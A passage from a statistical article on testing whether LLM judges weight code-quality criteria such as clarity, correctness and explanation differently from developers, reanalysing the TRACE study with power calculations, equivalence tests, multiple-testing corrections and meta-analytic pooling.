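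The correlation r can't be calculated from the published weights and their standard errors alone. *Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates* suggests assuming r is zero when the true correlation is safely positive, which makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow. A positive correlation is usually a fair assumption for a judge that agrees with people more often than chance.

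These intervals account only for sampling error. If the scorer makes a consistent mistake, it will recur in every resample, and the interval will narrow around the wrong value as the data grow.

### The smallest gap that 500 pairs can detect

Power is the probability that a test detects a true gap of a given size. For 80 percent power, the true gap has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80 percent of estimates to pass the threshold.

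Before collecting data, a rough standard error for one weight is

SE ≈ 1 / √(N × d × v)

where N is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the criterion, and v is the average of p(1 − p), about 0.2 when the verdicts are moderately predictable. With 500 pairs and a criterion on which 60 percent of them differ, this is 1/√60 = 0.13. The smallest detectable gap then depends on how strongly the two estimates correlate:

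| Correlation between the estimates | Responses differ in 60% of pairs | Responses differ in 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

These figures assume that the criterion is unrelated to the others. If the other criteria predict half of the variance in its scores, the detectable gaps are 1.4 times as large. For a more exact answer, the analyst can simulate verdicts from assumed weights and count how often the test detects the gap. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models' test scores, includes this kind of simulation for accuracy and lets the user set how often two models get the same questions wrong.

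The gaps that TRACE flagged range from 0.237 to 0.939. Its rule can flag a gap of 0.237 only if the judge's interval extends less than that from the judge's weight, which implies a standard error of at most about 0.12, close to the rough estimate above. If the human weight also had a standard error of 0.12 and the two estimates were independent, the direct test would require a gap of about 0.34. The largest gaps in TRACE would therefore probably pass the direct test, but some of the smallest might not.

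Low power also exaggerates the gaps that the test flags. Suppose the true gap is 0.2 and its standard error is 0.18. The direct test will flag the gap about one time in five, and only when the estimate is more than 0.35 from zero, so every flagged estimate in the right direction is at least 1.75 times the true gap.

Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many pairs, but fewer are needed if the responses in each pair differ on the criterion of interest. Running the judge several times on each pair also helps a little. Miller calculates that, when the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a test's questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. When estimating weights, the regression should include every verdict, grouped by pair, because taking a majority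 vote would make the judge look less noisy and so enlarge its weights. Repeated judge runs don't reduce the noise in the human weights, which usually rest on one verdict per pair.

### Showing that two weights are close

An unflagged gap isn't evidence that the judge and the human weight a criterion equally. With a standard error of 0.18, an estimated gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of up to 0.35 in either direction, as large as some that TRACE flagged. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reading "not significant" as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

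An equivalence test can show that a gap is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The analyst first sets bounds, −δ and +δ, within which a gap would be negligible. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true gap is at least δ and one of the hypothesis that it is at most −δ. If both tests reject at the 5 percent level, the analyst concludes that the weights are equivalent within the bounds. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test leaves 5 percent in one tail.

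The analyst has to set the equivalence bounds before seeing the results, because afterward they can always find bounds that support the conclusion they want. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance. It also runs a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be due to chance. Someone comparing weights could compare two runs of one judge in the same way, to check whether the procedure finds a gap where none exists.

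No standard value of δ exists for judges. Drug regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90 percent interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Applied to odds, those ratios correspond to a gap of ±0.22 on the log-odds scale, which would move an even choice to about 44 or 56 percent. A developer who uses a judge to rank models could instead set δ to the largest gap that leaves the ranking unchanged.

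With bounds of ±0.22, the two kinds of tests can give any of four results:

| Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.25 to 0.95 | 0.30 to 0.90 | A gap large enough to matter |
| 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.20 | A real gap, but negligible |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.21 | −0.08 to 0.18 | Equivalent within the bounds |
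| 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.20 to 0.50 | −0.15 to 0.45 | Undecided |

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. With 500 pairs and a standard error of 0.18, the 90 percent interval extends 0.30 in each direction, so it can't fit within ±0.22 even if the estimated gap is zero. For an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero, the standard error has to fall to about 0.076. That takes roughly 2,900 pairs if the two estimates are independent, or 1,400 if they correlate at 0.5. In a study the size of TRACE, most unflagged gaps therefore belong in the table's last row.

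## Testing many judges and many criteria at once

Even with the right standard error, a 95 percent interval flags a nonexistent gap 5 percent of the time. TRACE compares 13 judges with developers on ten criteria in each of three settings, which makes 390 gaps. If none of the gaps were real, a test with a true 5 percent error rate would still flag about 20, compared with the 35 that Mittal and colleagues flagged.

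The rule for flagging gaps treats the human weight as exact, which probably raises its error rate to between 8 and 18 percent. At those rates, chance alone would produce 31 to 70 flags, so a count of 35 is no evidence that any of the gaps are real. The size of the largest gaps is better evidence, since chance rarely produces a gap of 0.9 with 500 pairs. The flags are also unevenly spread, with 16 in code completion, 13 in chat and 6 in code edits. A true 5 percent error rate would give 6.5 in each setting.

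Chance flags also come in clusters, because all 13 judges are compared with the same human estimate. If the human weight on a criterion comes out two standard errors too high, each judge whose estimate is independent of it has a 52 percent chance of being flagged, so about seven of the 13 will seem to underweight that criterion. In code completion, five judges have flagged negative gaps on clarity. These could be five separate findings or the result of one human estimate that came out too high.

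### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag in a whole family of tests. For one judge and ten independent criteria at the 5 percent level, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, and for 390 it is practically 100 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which keeps the family-wise rate at or below 5 percent. With 390 tests, a gap then needs a p-value under 0.00013, or an estimate 3.8 standard errors from zero. (The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true gap is zero.)

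Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient standard based on the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. They also give a rough upper estimate of this rate, the number of tests times the significance level, divided by the number of flags. For TRACE, the estimate is 390 × 0.05 / 35, or 56 percent, even if the rule's error rate were really 5 percent.

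The choice between the two rates depends on the consequences of a mistake. A developer who will retrain a judge because of a single gap needs protection against any false flag. Researchers who want a list of gaps to study further can accept a few false ones, as long as most are real.

### Two procedures on ten p-values

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with i × q/m, where q is the false discovery rate the analyst will accept. It finds the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then flags that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value.

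The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure does the same after dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten tests, that sum is 2.93. The table below applies both procedures at q = 0.05 to one hypothetical judge and ten criteria. It omits four p-values: 0.11, 0.27, 0.52 and 0.80.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
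| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

Without a correction, six gaps pass. Benjamini-Hochberg flags five, Bonferroni two and Benjamini-Yekutieli one. The gap at rank 4 misses its own threshold, but Benjamini-Hochberg still flags it because the gap at rank 5 meets its threshold. In ten tests, a cutoff of 0.024 would produce at most 0.24 false flags on average, which is under 5 percent of the five flags. A cutoff of 0.021 would produce at most 0.21, which is slightly over 5 percent of four flags.

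The choice of correction can change a study's conclusions. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed a trial of a heart attack treatment with 15 outcomes, in which the p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095. Three other outcomes were significant under the Bonferroni correction, and their procedure added mortality as a fourth.

If every gap in TRACE has a standard error of 0.18, roughly the figure for 500 pairs and independent estimates, Bonferroni would keep about six of the 35 flagged gaps and Benjamini-Hochberg about a dozen. These counts are approximate because the judges' weights are not equally precise. No correction can fix incorrect p-values, so the analyst has to compute them from the standard error of the gap itself. Dividing the gap by its bootstrap standard error is also better than counting resamples on the far side of zero, because with 10,000 resamples, the p-value can be under 0.00013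 only if no resamples fall there.

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof requires independent tests, but tests of gaps from the same pairs are not independent. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence. One case it covers is the comparison of several treatments with a single control, which resembles the comparison of several judges with one human weight. But the proof for that case is for one-sided tests, and the paper leaves open how far it extends to two-sided tests. Correlated criteria are a further difficulty, because the errors in their estimated weights tend to have opposite signs.

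Their modified procedure is valid under any dependence, but it is stricter. With 390 tests the sum is 6.5, so q falls from 5 percent to 0.76 percent. For the related test of whether any effect exists, they describe the worst-case distribution as "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". A reasonable compromise is to use Benjamini-Hochberg and mark the gaps that remain significant under the modified procedure.

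The analyst must also decide which tests belong to one family: all 390, the 130 in one setting, or the ten for one judge. This choice matters less when controlling the false discovery rate than when controlling the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss a 1979 study of children exposed to low levels of lead, which measured 35 outcomes in three groups. A family-wise correction yields six effects when applied within each group, but only two when applied across all 35 outcomes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, yields nine in both cases.

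### From 35 gaps to eight criteria

The first version of the TRACE paper, from March 2026, leads with the 35 flagged gaps between individual judges and developers. The revised version moves them to an appendix. Mittal and colleagues instead report eight "significantly misaligned rubric items" in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. These are criteria on which the judges as a group differ from developers.

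The original 35 gaps are out of 390 combinations of a judge and a criterion, while the new eight are out of 30 criteria, ten per setting, so the difference does not mean that 27 of the original gaps were mistakes. At a true 5 percent error rate, chance would produce about 20 gaps among the 390 combinations and one or two among the 30 criteria.

The single-judge test and the group test can each find a gap that the other misses. If one judge has a gap of −0.9 on a criterion and the other 12 have none, the single-judge test will probably flag it and the group test probably won't. If all 13 judges have an estimated gap of −0.2 and each weight has a standard error of 0.12, TRACE's single-judge rule flags none of them, because it requires a gap of 0.24. Averaging 13 independent estimates would reduce the standard error to 0.033, so the same gap would be six standard errors from zero.

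The single-judge results are useful to a developer choosing a judge. A general claim about how language models evaluate code should rest on the group result, and the eight criteria still need a correction for 30 tests. The paper describes no correction for either count.

### Pooling the judges' weights

The revised version combines the judges' weights with random-effects meta-analysis, a method for summarizing separate studies whose true results may differ. It treats judge j's estimated weight on a criterion as

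bⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eⱼ

where μ is the average weight in a population of judges, uⱼ is how far this judge's true weight lies from that average, and eⱼ is sampling error. The variance of the u's is the between-judge variance, τ². The variance of eⱼ is the square of the judge's standard error, sⱼ². Each estimate counts in proportion to its precision,

cⱼ = 1/(sⱼ² + τ²)

and the pooled weight is Σcⱼbⱼ / Σcⱼ, with a standard error of 1/√Σcⱼ.

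The one unknown is τ². Mittal and colleagues estimate it with a method from metrology, which Paule and Mandel (1982), in *Consensus Values and Weighting Factors*, devised for combining measurements from several experiments. If the c's are right, each squared deviation cⱼ(bⱼ − μ)² averages 1. Estimating μ from the same m judges uses up one of them, so the method looks for the τ² at which

Σcⱼ(bⱼ − pooled weight)² = m − 1

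Consider three hypothetical judges and their weights on clarity:

| Judge | Weight | Standard error | Share of pooled weight if τ² = 0 | Share if τ² = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 44% | 39% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 44% | 39% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 11% | 22% |

1. Start with τ² = 0. The c's are 100, 100 and 25, and the pooled weight is 0.40.
2. Compute the sum of squared deviations. It is 100 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.04 + 0 = 8, and the target is 2, so the judges differ by more than sampling error can easily explain.
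3. Raise τ² by (8 − 2)/Σcⱼ²(bⱼ − 0.40)² = 6/800 = 0.0075, and recompute everything. Further rounds give 0.017, 0.026, 0.0296 and finally 0.030, where the sum is 2. (If the sum in step 2 had been below 2, τ² would stay at zero.)
4. Compute the pooled weight and its standard error. The c's are now 25, 25 and 14.3, so the standard error is 1/√64.3 = 0.125. The pooled weight is still 0.40, because C lies exactly halfway between A and B. Usually it shifts as τ² grows.
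5. Compare the result with the human weight, here 0.70. The pooled gap is −0.30, or 2.4 standard errors, which passes the usual cutoff of 1.96.

The update in step 3 comes from Paule and Mandel's *Consensus Values, Regressions, and Weighting Factors* (1989), which applies it to laboratories' measurements of oxygen in silicon wafers. Paule and Mandel acknowledged that they had no proof that the resulting weighting is optimal.

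Step 5 has two weaknesses. With only three judges, the estimate of τ² is very imprecise, and under a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, the gap would have to be 4.3 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be significant. With TRACE's 13 judges the threshold is 2.2, so this matters less. The test also treats the human weight as exact. If that weight has a standard error of 0.12 and is independent of the judges' estimates, the pooled gap has a standard error of √(0.125² + 0.12²) = 0.173, and −0.30 is only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

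### Judges are not independent studies

In a medical meta-analysis, each study usually has its own patients. The judges in TRACE all see the same pairs, so an unusual sample shifts many of their weights together. Write s for the standard error of each judge's weight, h for that of the human weight, ρ for the correlation between two judges' estimates and r for the correlation between a judge's estimate and the human's. With m equally precise judges, the variance of the pooled gap is

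τ²/m + s²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m + h² − 2rsh

The standard formula leaves out both correlations. It also underestimates τ², because judges that err together look more alike than they are.

Suppose that s and h are both 0.12, ρ is 0.4 and r is 0.2. Judges plausibly correlate more with one another than with humans, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that models agreed with one another more than with human labels. With these values, 13 judges reduce sampling error only as much as 2.2 independent judges would. The table shows how a pooled test would perform when the true pooled gap is zero if it ignored ρ, r and the uncertainty in the human weight.

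| Between-judge standard deviation (τ) | Standard error the test uses | Actual standard error | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.123 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.038 | 0.126 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.135 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 0.148 | 25% |

Most of the excess false flags come from the human weight. Adding h² to the test's variance brings the false-flag rate back to about 5 percent in every row, because the two correlations roughly cancel when ρ is twice r. With a ρ of 0.6 and no variation between judges, the corrected rate would be about 7 percent.

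Mittal and colleagues do not state whether their pooled test includes the uncertainty in the human weight. If it doesn't, the last row implies seven or eight false flags among 30 criteria, and they report eight. This doesn't show that their findings are false, because the correlations here are assumptions, but it makes the missing detail important.

Adding more judges would hardly improve precision. In the first row, an unlimited number of them would reduce the actual standard error from 0.123 to 0.120. With the actual standard error of 0.123, the 13 gaps of −0.2 from earlier are 1.6 standard errors from zero, rather than six. A more precise result requires more pairs with human verdicts.

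The judges' true weights may be related as well. Four of the 13 judges come from OpenAI, and another four are Llama models or fine-tuned from them. If models from the same family have similar true weights, the 13 judges give less information about the population of judges than 13 independent ones would, and τ²/m is too small.

### A joint bootstrap and a hierarchical model

The bootstrap for a single gap extends to the whole panel. Each resample keeps all 13 judges' verdicts on a pair together with the human one, and the analyst records the average of the 13 gaps on each criterion. This accounts for both correlations and the uncertainty in the human weight, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them separately. The result applies only to these 13 judges. To generalize to others, the analyst has to resample judges too, preferably by whole model families, although with so few families the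 interval will be rough.

The same resamples can also control the family-wise error rate. In each one, the analyst measures how many standard errors each gap has moved from its original estimate and records the largest movement among all 390 gaps. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the cutoff for every gap. Because correlated gaps move together, this cutoff is usually lower than Bonferroni's. Benjamini and Yekutieli mention an experiment comparing six groups of mice with one control group, in which a resampling method of this type found three differences and Benjamini-Hochberg found four.

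A hierarchical model puts all the verdicts into a single regression. For criterion k, judge j's weight is

βⱼₖ = β_Hₖ + δₖ + uⱼₖ

where β_Hₖ is the human weight, δₖ is the average gap and uⱼₖ is the judge's own departure from that average, with variance τₖ². To allow for verdicts that agree beyond what the criteria predict, the model adds a random term for each pair that all raters share and another that only the judges share. A term for each model family can absorb inherited priorities. The pair terms take over some of the unexplained noise, which enlarges logistic weights, so these weights are not comparable with ones from separate regressions.

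This model estimates the average gap and the individual gaps together, and it pulls imprecise estimates toward the average. In the three-judge example, A's weight keeps τ²/(τ² + s²) = 0.03/0.04, or 75 percent, of its distance from 0.40, so it moves from 0.20 to 0.25. An estimate with C's standard error would keep only 43 percent. Extreme gaps that are largely due to chance therefore shrink the most, which reduces the multiple-testing problem without a separate correction. The model requires an assumption about how judges' weights vary, usually that they follow a normal distribution.

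### Judges that err in opposite directions

The average gap between judges and humans can be close to zero because every judge is close to the human weight or because large gaps in opposite directions cancel. TRACE flags single-judge gaps in both directions on two criteria. On completeness in chat, the flagged gaps are +0.939, −0.606 and −0.394, which average −0.02. On clarity in code edits, they are −0.534, −0.431 and +0.489, which average −0.16. A pooled test of either set of three judges could easily show no gap, even though each judge differs greatly from developers.

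The between-judge variance reveals this. If the three gaps on completeness each had a standard error of 0.18, the Paule-Mandel estimate of τ would be 0.82, far larger than the average gap. A pooled weight should therefore always appear with its τ, or with a range for the weight of a new judge, which is roughly

pooled weight ± 1.96 √(τ² + SE²)

For judges A, B and C, this range runs from −0.02 to 0.82. It includes both zero and the human weight of 0.70, so the pooled value of 0.40 is a poor guide to any particular judge's weight.

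The analyst can instead test whether all the judges' gaps on a criterion are zero, rather than whether their average is zero. If the gaps are independent, the analyst divides each by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. Two judges with gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 and standard errors of 0.18 each have an average gap of zero, but the sum of squares is 15.4, well above the 5 percent cutoff of 6.0. Gaps measured against the same human weight are correlated, so the actual calculation needs their covariances, which the joint bootstrap supplies.

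## What has been found for code: correctness, clarity and explanation

TRACE's evidence is weaker than a list of 35 gaps suggests, because of sampling error and the number of tests. It is still the most direct evidence on how judges and developers weight the qualities of code, and later studies of newer judges are relevant to parts of it.

### Three settings and 13 judges

Mittal and colleagues took about 500 preferences from each of three sources. In all three, developers chose between answers to their own requests.

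| | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Copilot Arena | EDIT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
| What the judge sees besides the two responses | The code around the cursor | An instruction, the highlighted code and the rest of the file | The prompt |
| Programming languages | 39 | 43 | 57 |
| Median number of line changes separating the two responses | 5 | 9 | 123 |

Two code completions usually differ in only a few lines, so they are likely to tie on many criteria. Chat answers differ in far more lines and can differ on many criteria at once, which makes it harder to tell which criterion determined the choice.

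The chat pairs also went through the most filtering. Mittal and colleagues kept only conversations with a single prompt and a single answer from each model, with code in both answers. They looked for requests to change or repair code and dropped prompts that mainly asked for an explanation. Three annotators then picked the final set by hand.

Seven of the 13 judges are general-purpose models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B. Four are language models fine-tuned for judging: Prometheus 2, Atla Selene 1, its smaller version Selene 1 Mini, and Skywork Critic. The other two, PairRM and GRM-Gemma-2B, are reward models. The newest judges date from 2025, so all 13 are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

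### How often the judges match developers

TRACE gives two accuracy figures for each language model. Consistent accuracy leaves out verdicts that are unusable or change with the order of the responses, and strict accuracy counts them as wrong. The reward models' verdicts don't depend on order, so their two figures are equal. The table lists consistent accuracy first and strict accuracy second, both in percent.

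| Judge | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 38.8 | 64.5 / 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7 / 41.0 | 52.0 / 28.6 | 65.2 / 45.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7 / 54.2 | 53.4 / 40.8 | 62.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.2 / 51.4 | 53.8 / 41.6 | 65.6 / 57.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.0 / 46.4 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 27.8 |
| o3-mini | 57.5 / 46.6 | 53.2 / 36.6 | 66.3 / 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 / 38.6 | 54.1 / 34.6 | 63.6 / 49.0 |
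| Skywork Critic | 63.3 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 32.0 | 61.9 / 51.6 |
| Atla Selene 1 | 62.0 / 46.0 | 54.4 / 30.4 | 67.4 / 24.4 |
| Atla Selene 1 Mini | 59.0 / 37.7 | 51.8 / 31.6 | 63.8 / 19.0 |
| Prometheus 2 | 53.6 / 29.6 | 52.2 / 26.0 | 58.8 / 25.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 60.8 | 45.8 | 53.4 |
| PairRM | 50.6 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

Mittal and colleagues report in their ICML abstract that even the best judges align with human preference only 6 to 18 percent above chance. These figures match the results for consistent accuracy, where the best judge reaches 56.1 percent on edits, 67.4 percent on chat and 68.1 percent on completions, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

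A judge that guesses separately in each order would score 25 percent on strict accuracy, because it has to be right both times. GPT-5's 40.8 percent on edits is therefore better than chance, even though it is below 50 percent. Much of that advantage comes from consistency, though, since GPT-5 is right on only 53.4 percent of the edits where it gives the same verdict in both orders.

For edits, there is little evidence that any judge can predict developers' choices. Skywork Critic was correct on 160 of 285 pairs (56.1 percent). If 13 judges guessed independently on those pairs, the chance that at least one would do this well is about one in four.

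The three engineers' majority choice matched the developer's more often, in 83 percent of completions, 67 percent of edits and 70 percent of chat answers. Each setting had only 30 pairs, so the 95 percent intervals are wide, at roughly 66 to 93 percent, 49 to 81 percent and 52 to 83 percent. A majority of three is also more reliable than one person. If each engineer matched the developer 75 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would match 84 percent of the time.

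In the first version of the paper, the best judges scored 12 to 23 points below the engineers on strict accuracy. That comparison favors the engineers, who saw each pair once, while the judges had to be right in both orders. On consistent accuracy, the gap is 15 points for completions, 11 for edits and 3 for chat. But this measure makes judges that often contradict themselves look better than they are. Atla Selene 1 has the best consistent accuracy on chat, but that score is based on only 181 of the 500 pairs.

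### The 35 flagged gaps

The table lists every gap that TRACE flagged between a single judge and the developers. Some of the smaller gaps are probably due to chance.

| Setting | Criterion | Judge's weight minus human weight |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicitness and clarity | Prometheus 2 −0.92, GRM-Gemma −0.72, Skywork Critic −0.61, GPT-5 mini −0.58, GPT-5 −0.50 |
| | Functional and logical alignment | GRM-Gemma +0.69, PairRM +0.67, GPT-5 +0.57, GPT-5 mini +0.52 |
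| | Flexibility and generality | GRM-Gemma +0.41, o3-mini +0.37 |
| | Engagement and user interaction | PairRM +0.33, GPT-5 mini +0.31 |
| | Syntax and structural consistency | Atla Selene 1 +0.48 |
| | Explanatory and ethical awareness | o3-mini −0.32 |
| | Creativity and innovation | Atla Selene 1 −0.29 |
| Edits | Explicitness and clarity | DeepSeek-R1 −0.53, Llama-3.1-70B −0.43, Skywork Critic +0.49 |
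| | Data and type management | GRM-Gemma +0.38 |
| | Conformance to standards | GPT-4o +0.36 |
| | Modularity and abstraction | Skywork Critic +0.35 |
| Chat | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity | o3-mini −0.74, Prometheus 2 −0.70, GPT-5 mini −0.63 |
| | Code explanation and clarity | GPT-5 +0.36, o3-mini +0.33, GPT-4o +0.30, Skywork Critic +0.28 |
| | Completeness and precision | Prometheus 2 +0.94, Llama-3.1-70B −0.61, GPT-4o −0.39 |
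| | Error-free and clarity of presentation | GPT-4o +0.41 |
| | User interaction and feedback responsiveness | Claude Sonnet 4 +0.26 |
| | Modularity and code structure | Skywork Critic +0.24 |

Sixteen of these gaps come from judges that could not take in all of the material. The four fine-tuned judges and the two reward models have input limits of between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and Mittal and colleagues shortened any prompt that didn't fit. Their separate accuracy figures for whole and shortened prompts imply that Prometheus 2 received only 54 of the 500 chat prompts whole. Its +0.94 on completeness, the largest gap in the table, therefore comes mostly from shortened prompts.

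On completions, GRM-Gemma matched the developer's choice for all 68 of the shortened prompts but only 55 percent of the whole ones. The perfect score on shortened prompts suggests an artifact, perhaps in how the code handles tied scores, since the developer's choice is the second completion in every pair. The general-purpose models' gaps are safer to interpret, and on completions the gaps for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini show the same pattern as those for the reward models.

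### Correctness against clarity in completions

That pattern is to give too little weight to clarity and too much to function. Mittal and colleagues illustrate each criterion with short pieces of code. For clarity, the variable name `user_count` is better than `uc`. For functional and logical alignment, the good version tests for a positive number, as the task requires, and the bad version tests for a negative one.

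Their main example is a Java method called `stockSpan`. Given a list of daily stock prices, it must count, for each day, the consecutive earlier days with a price no higher than that day's. One completion loops over every day with no special case. The other first sets `span[0] = 1`, the answer for the first day, and starts its loop on the second day. The scorer rated the version with the explicit base case higher on clarity and the plain loop higher on functional alignment. The developer chose the explicit base case, but five of the eight judges that gave a consistent verdict chose the plain loop.

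For GPT-5, this effect can be large. If one completion is clearer, the other is better on function, and they are otherwise equal, developers might pick the clearer one 60 percent of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). GPT-5 gives clarity 0.50 less weight than developers do and function 0.57 more, so its log-odds of picking the clearer completion are 1.07 lower. This divides the odds by 2.9, so GPT-5 would pick the clearer completion 34 percent of the time.

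However, the example also casts doubt on what the functional criterion measures. The usual loop gives the first day a span of 1 anyway, so the two versions should return the same numbers, except that the one with the explicit base case would crash on an empty list. The paper marks that version down because the extra base case strays from the "minimal functional pattern", which is a point about style. If the scorer often reasons like this, a positive gap on functional alignment partly reflects a preference for shorter code.

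Mittal and colleagues suggest that judges favor what they can check in the snippet itself, such as whether the logic is consistent, and that clarity depends more on context the judge lacks. Developers consider that context, such as a team's conventions, when they decide whether to insert a completion. The study did not test this explanation by giving judges the missing context. Its human baseline is some evidence against it, because the engineers saw no more of the project than the judges did and their majority still agreed with the developer on 25 of 30 completions.

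There is separate evidence that developers don't choose code on function alone. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 instructions on matters such as line length, documentation and error handling, each with a program that checks whether code complies. They measured how well 31 models followed these instructions and how often the models' code worked. A combination of the two measures tracked users' ratings of the models on Chatbot Arena's coding questions better than either measure alone. They also point out that Copilot Arena's ranking of models correlates weakly or even negatively with the models' scores on popular tests of functional correctness.

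These comparisons are between whole models, so they don't show how much correctness counts in a choice between two answers. If the leading models nearly all write working code, correctness can't separate them, however much developers care about it. Still, a judge that focuses on whether code works would have trouble predicting such rankings. NVIDIA's Qwen3-Nemotron-32B, which Mittal and colleagues tested outside their main 13 models, seems to be such a judge. It scores 90.5 percent on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test in which one answer is objectively correct, but it matched only 51 to 57 percent of developers' choices.

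### Explanation and domain detail in chat

In chat, four judges gave code explanation more weight than developers did, and three gave domain-specific detail less. The domain-detail criterion favors a solution designed for the problem over a generic one, for example a suitable database index over a plain list. Mittal and colleagues conclude that developers want answers adapted to their problem without too much explanation.

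Their filter limits this conclusion. They dropped prompts that mainly asked for an explanation, so the remaining developers mostly wanted working changes to code. People learning a language might weight explanation quite differently. The abstract also describes judges as preferring "longer" explanations, but the criterion is about clear and detailed ones. Three of the four judges with a flagged gap on explanation come from OpenAI, as does the scorer, so shared errors could explain part of the overweighting. This objection applies less to the underweighting of domain detail.

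The filter also creates a problem for the criterion on feedback, which rewards responses that adapt to the user's earlier feedback. Every conversation has only one prompt, so there is no earlier feedback. Claude Sonnet 4's gap of +0.26 must reflect something else that the scorer read into the answers.

Developers also disagree about explanation inside code. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected ratings from 73 programmers on 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in a pair solve the same problem but are at opposite ends of one quality: commenting, modularity, computational complexity or readability. Three programmers rated each pair from 0, a strong preference for the first snippet, to 5, a strong preference for the second. Two programmers' ratings of the same pair differed by an average of 1.93 points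 for commenting, the most of any quality, and 1.49 for readability. A single human weight on explanation may therefore average over developers who want different amounts of it.

### Clarity in edits

The flagged gaps on clarity in edits include both overweighting and underweighting. Skywork Critic overweights clarity in edits but underweights the criterion of the same name in completions.

A difference in definitions may explain some of this. For completions, clarity means code that can be understood without further analysis. The definition for edits adds detailed documentation, and its example of good code begins with a comment. A judge that rewards comments but ignores variable names could therefore underweight clarity for completions and overweight it for edits. The prompts also differ, and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier research that judges' decisions about code are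 sensitive to the model, the task format and the prompt.

Mittal and colleagues interpret the negative gaps as a sign that judges treat an edit as a set of constraints to satisfy, while developers also want it to improve the code. The edit data give this interpretation little support, because the judges split two to one and accuracy is close to chance.

### Established measures of software quality

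Of the 16 themes into which Mittal and colleagues grouped their criteria, 11 have a counterpart in published measures of code quality:

| Theme | Counterpart in earlier work |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Published classifications of coding rules |
| Presentation and formatting | Professional and classroom grading rubrics |
| Conciseness | Complexity measures, such as the number of independent paths through a program |
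| Correctness | Functional and methodological correctness |
| Error handling | Reliability |
| Data and type management | Type safety and error prevention |
| Efficiency | Running time and memory use |
| Clarity, modularity, completeness | Readability, design quality, coverage of the problem |
| Standards and conventions | Adherence to established patterns |

The other five are instruction following, domain-specific detail, user-centeredness, creativity, and explanatory and ethical awareness. Creativity differs most from the older measures, which give higher scores to predictable code.

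The paper counts significant gaps between judges and developers on six of the 11 established themes, so their disagreement isn't confined to new or vaguely defined qualities. But these themes match established qualities in name and meaning, not in how they are measured. A tool can count the paths through a program, while TRACE's conciseness score is a language model's opinion about which of two responses is simpler, so a gap on conciseness doesn't show how a judge would respond to the traditional measure. Zhong and colleagues' checking programs could supply criterion scores that don't depend on a model's opinion, at least for qualities that a program can verify.

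### Newer judges

Later studies have tested stronger models on code, but they measure agreement with people and do not compare fitted weights. (Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, did fit weights for 21 judges, many of them recent, though not specifically on code.)

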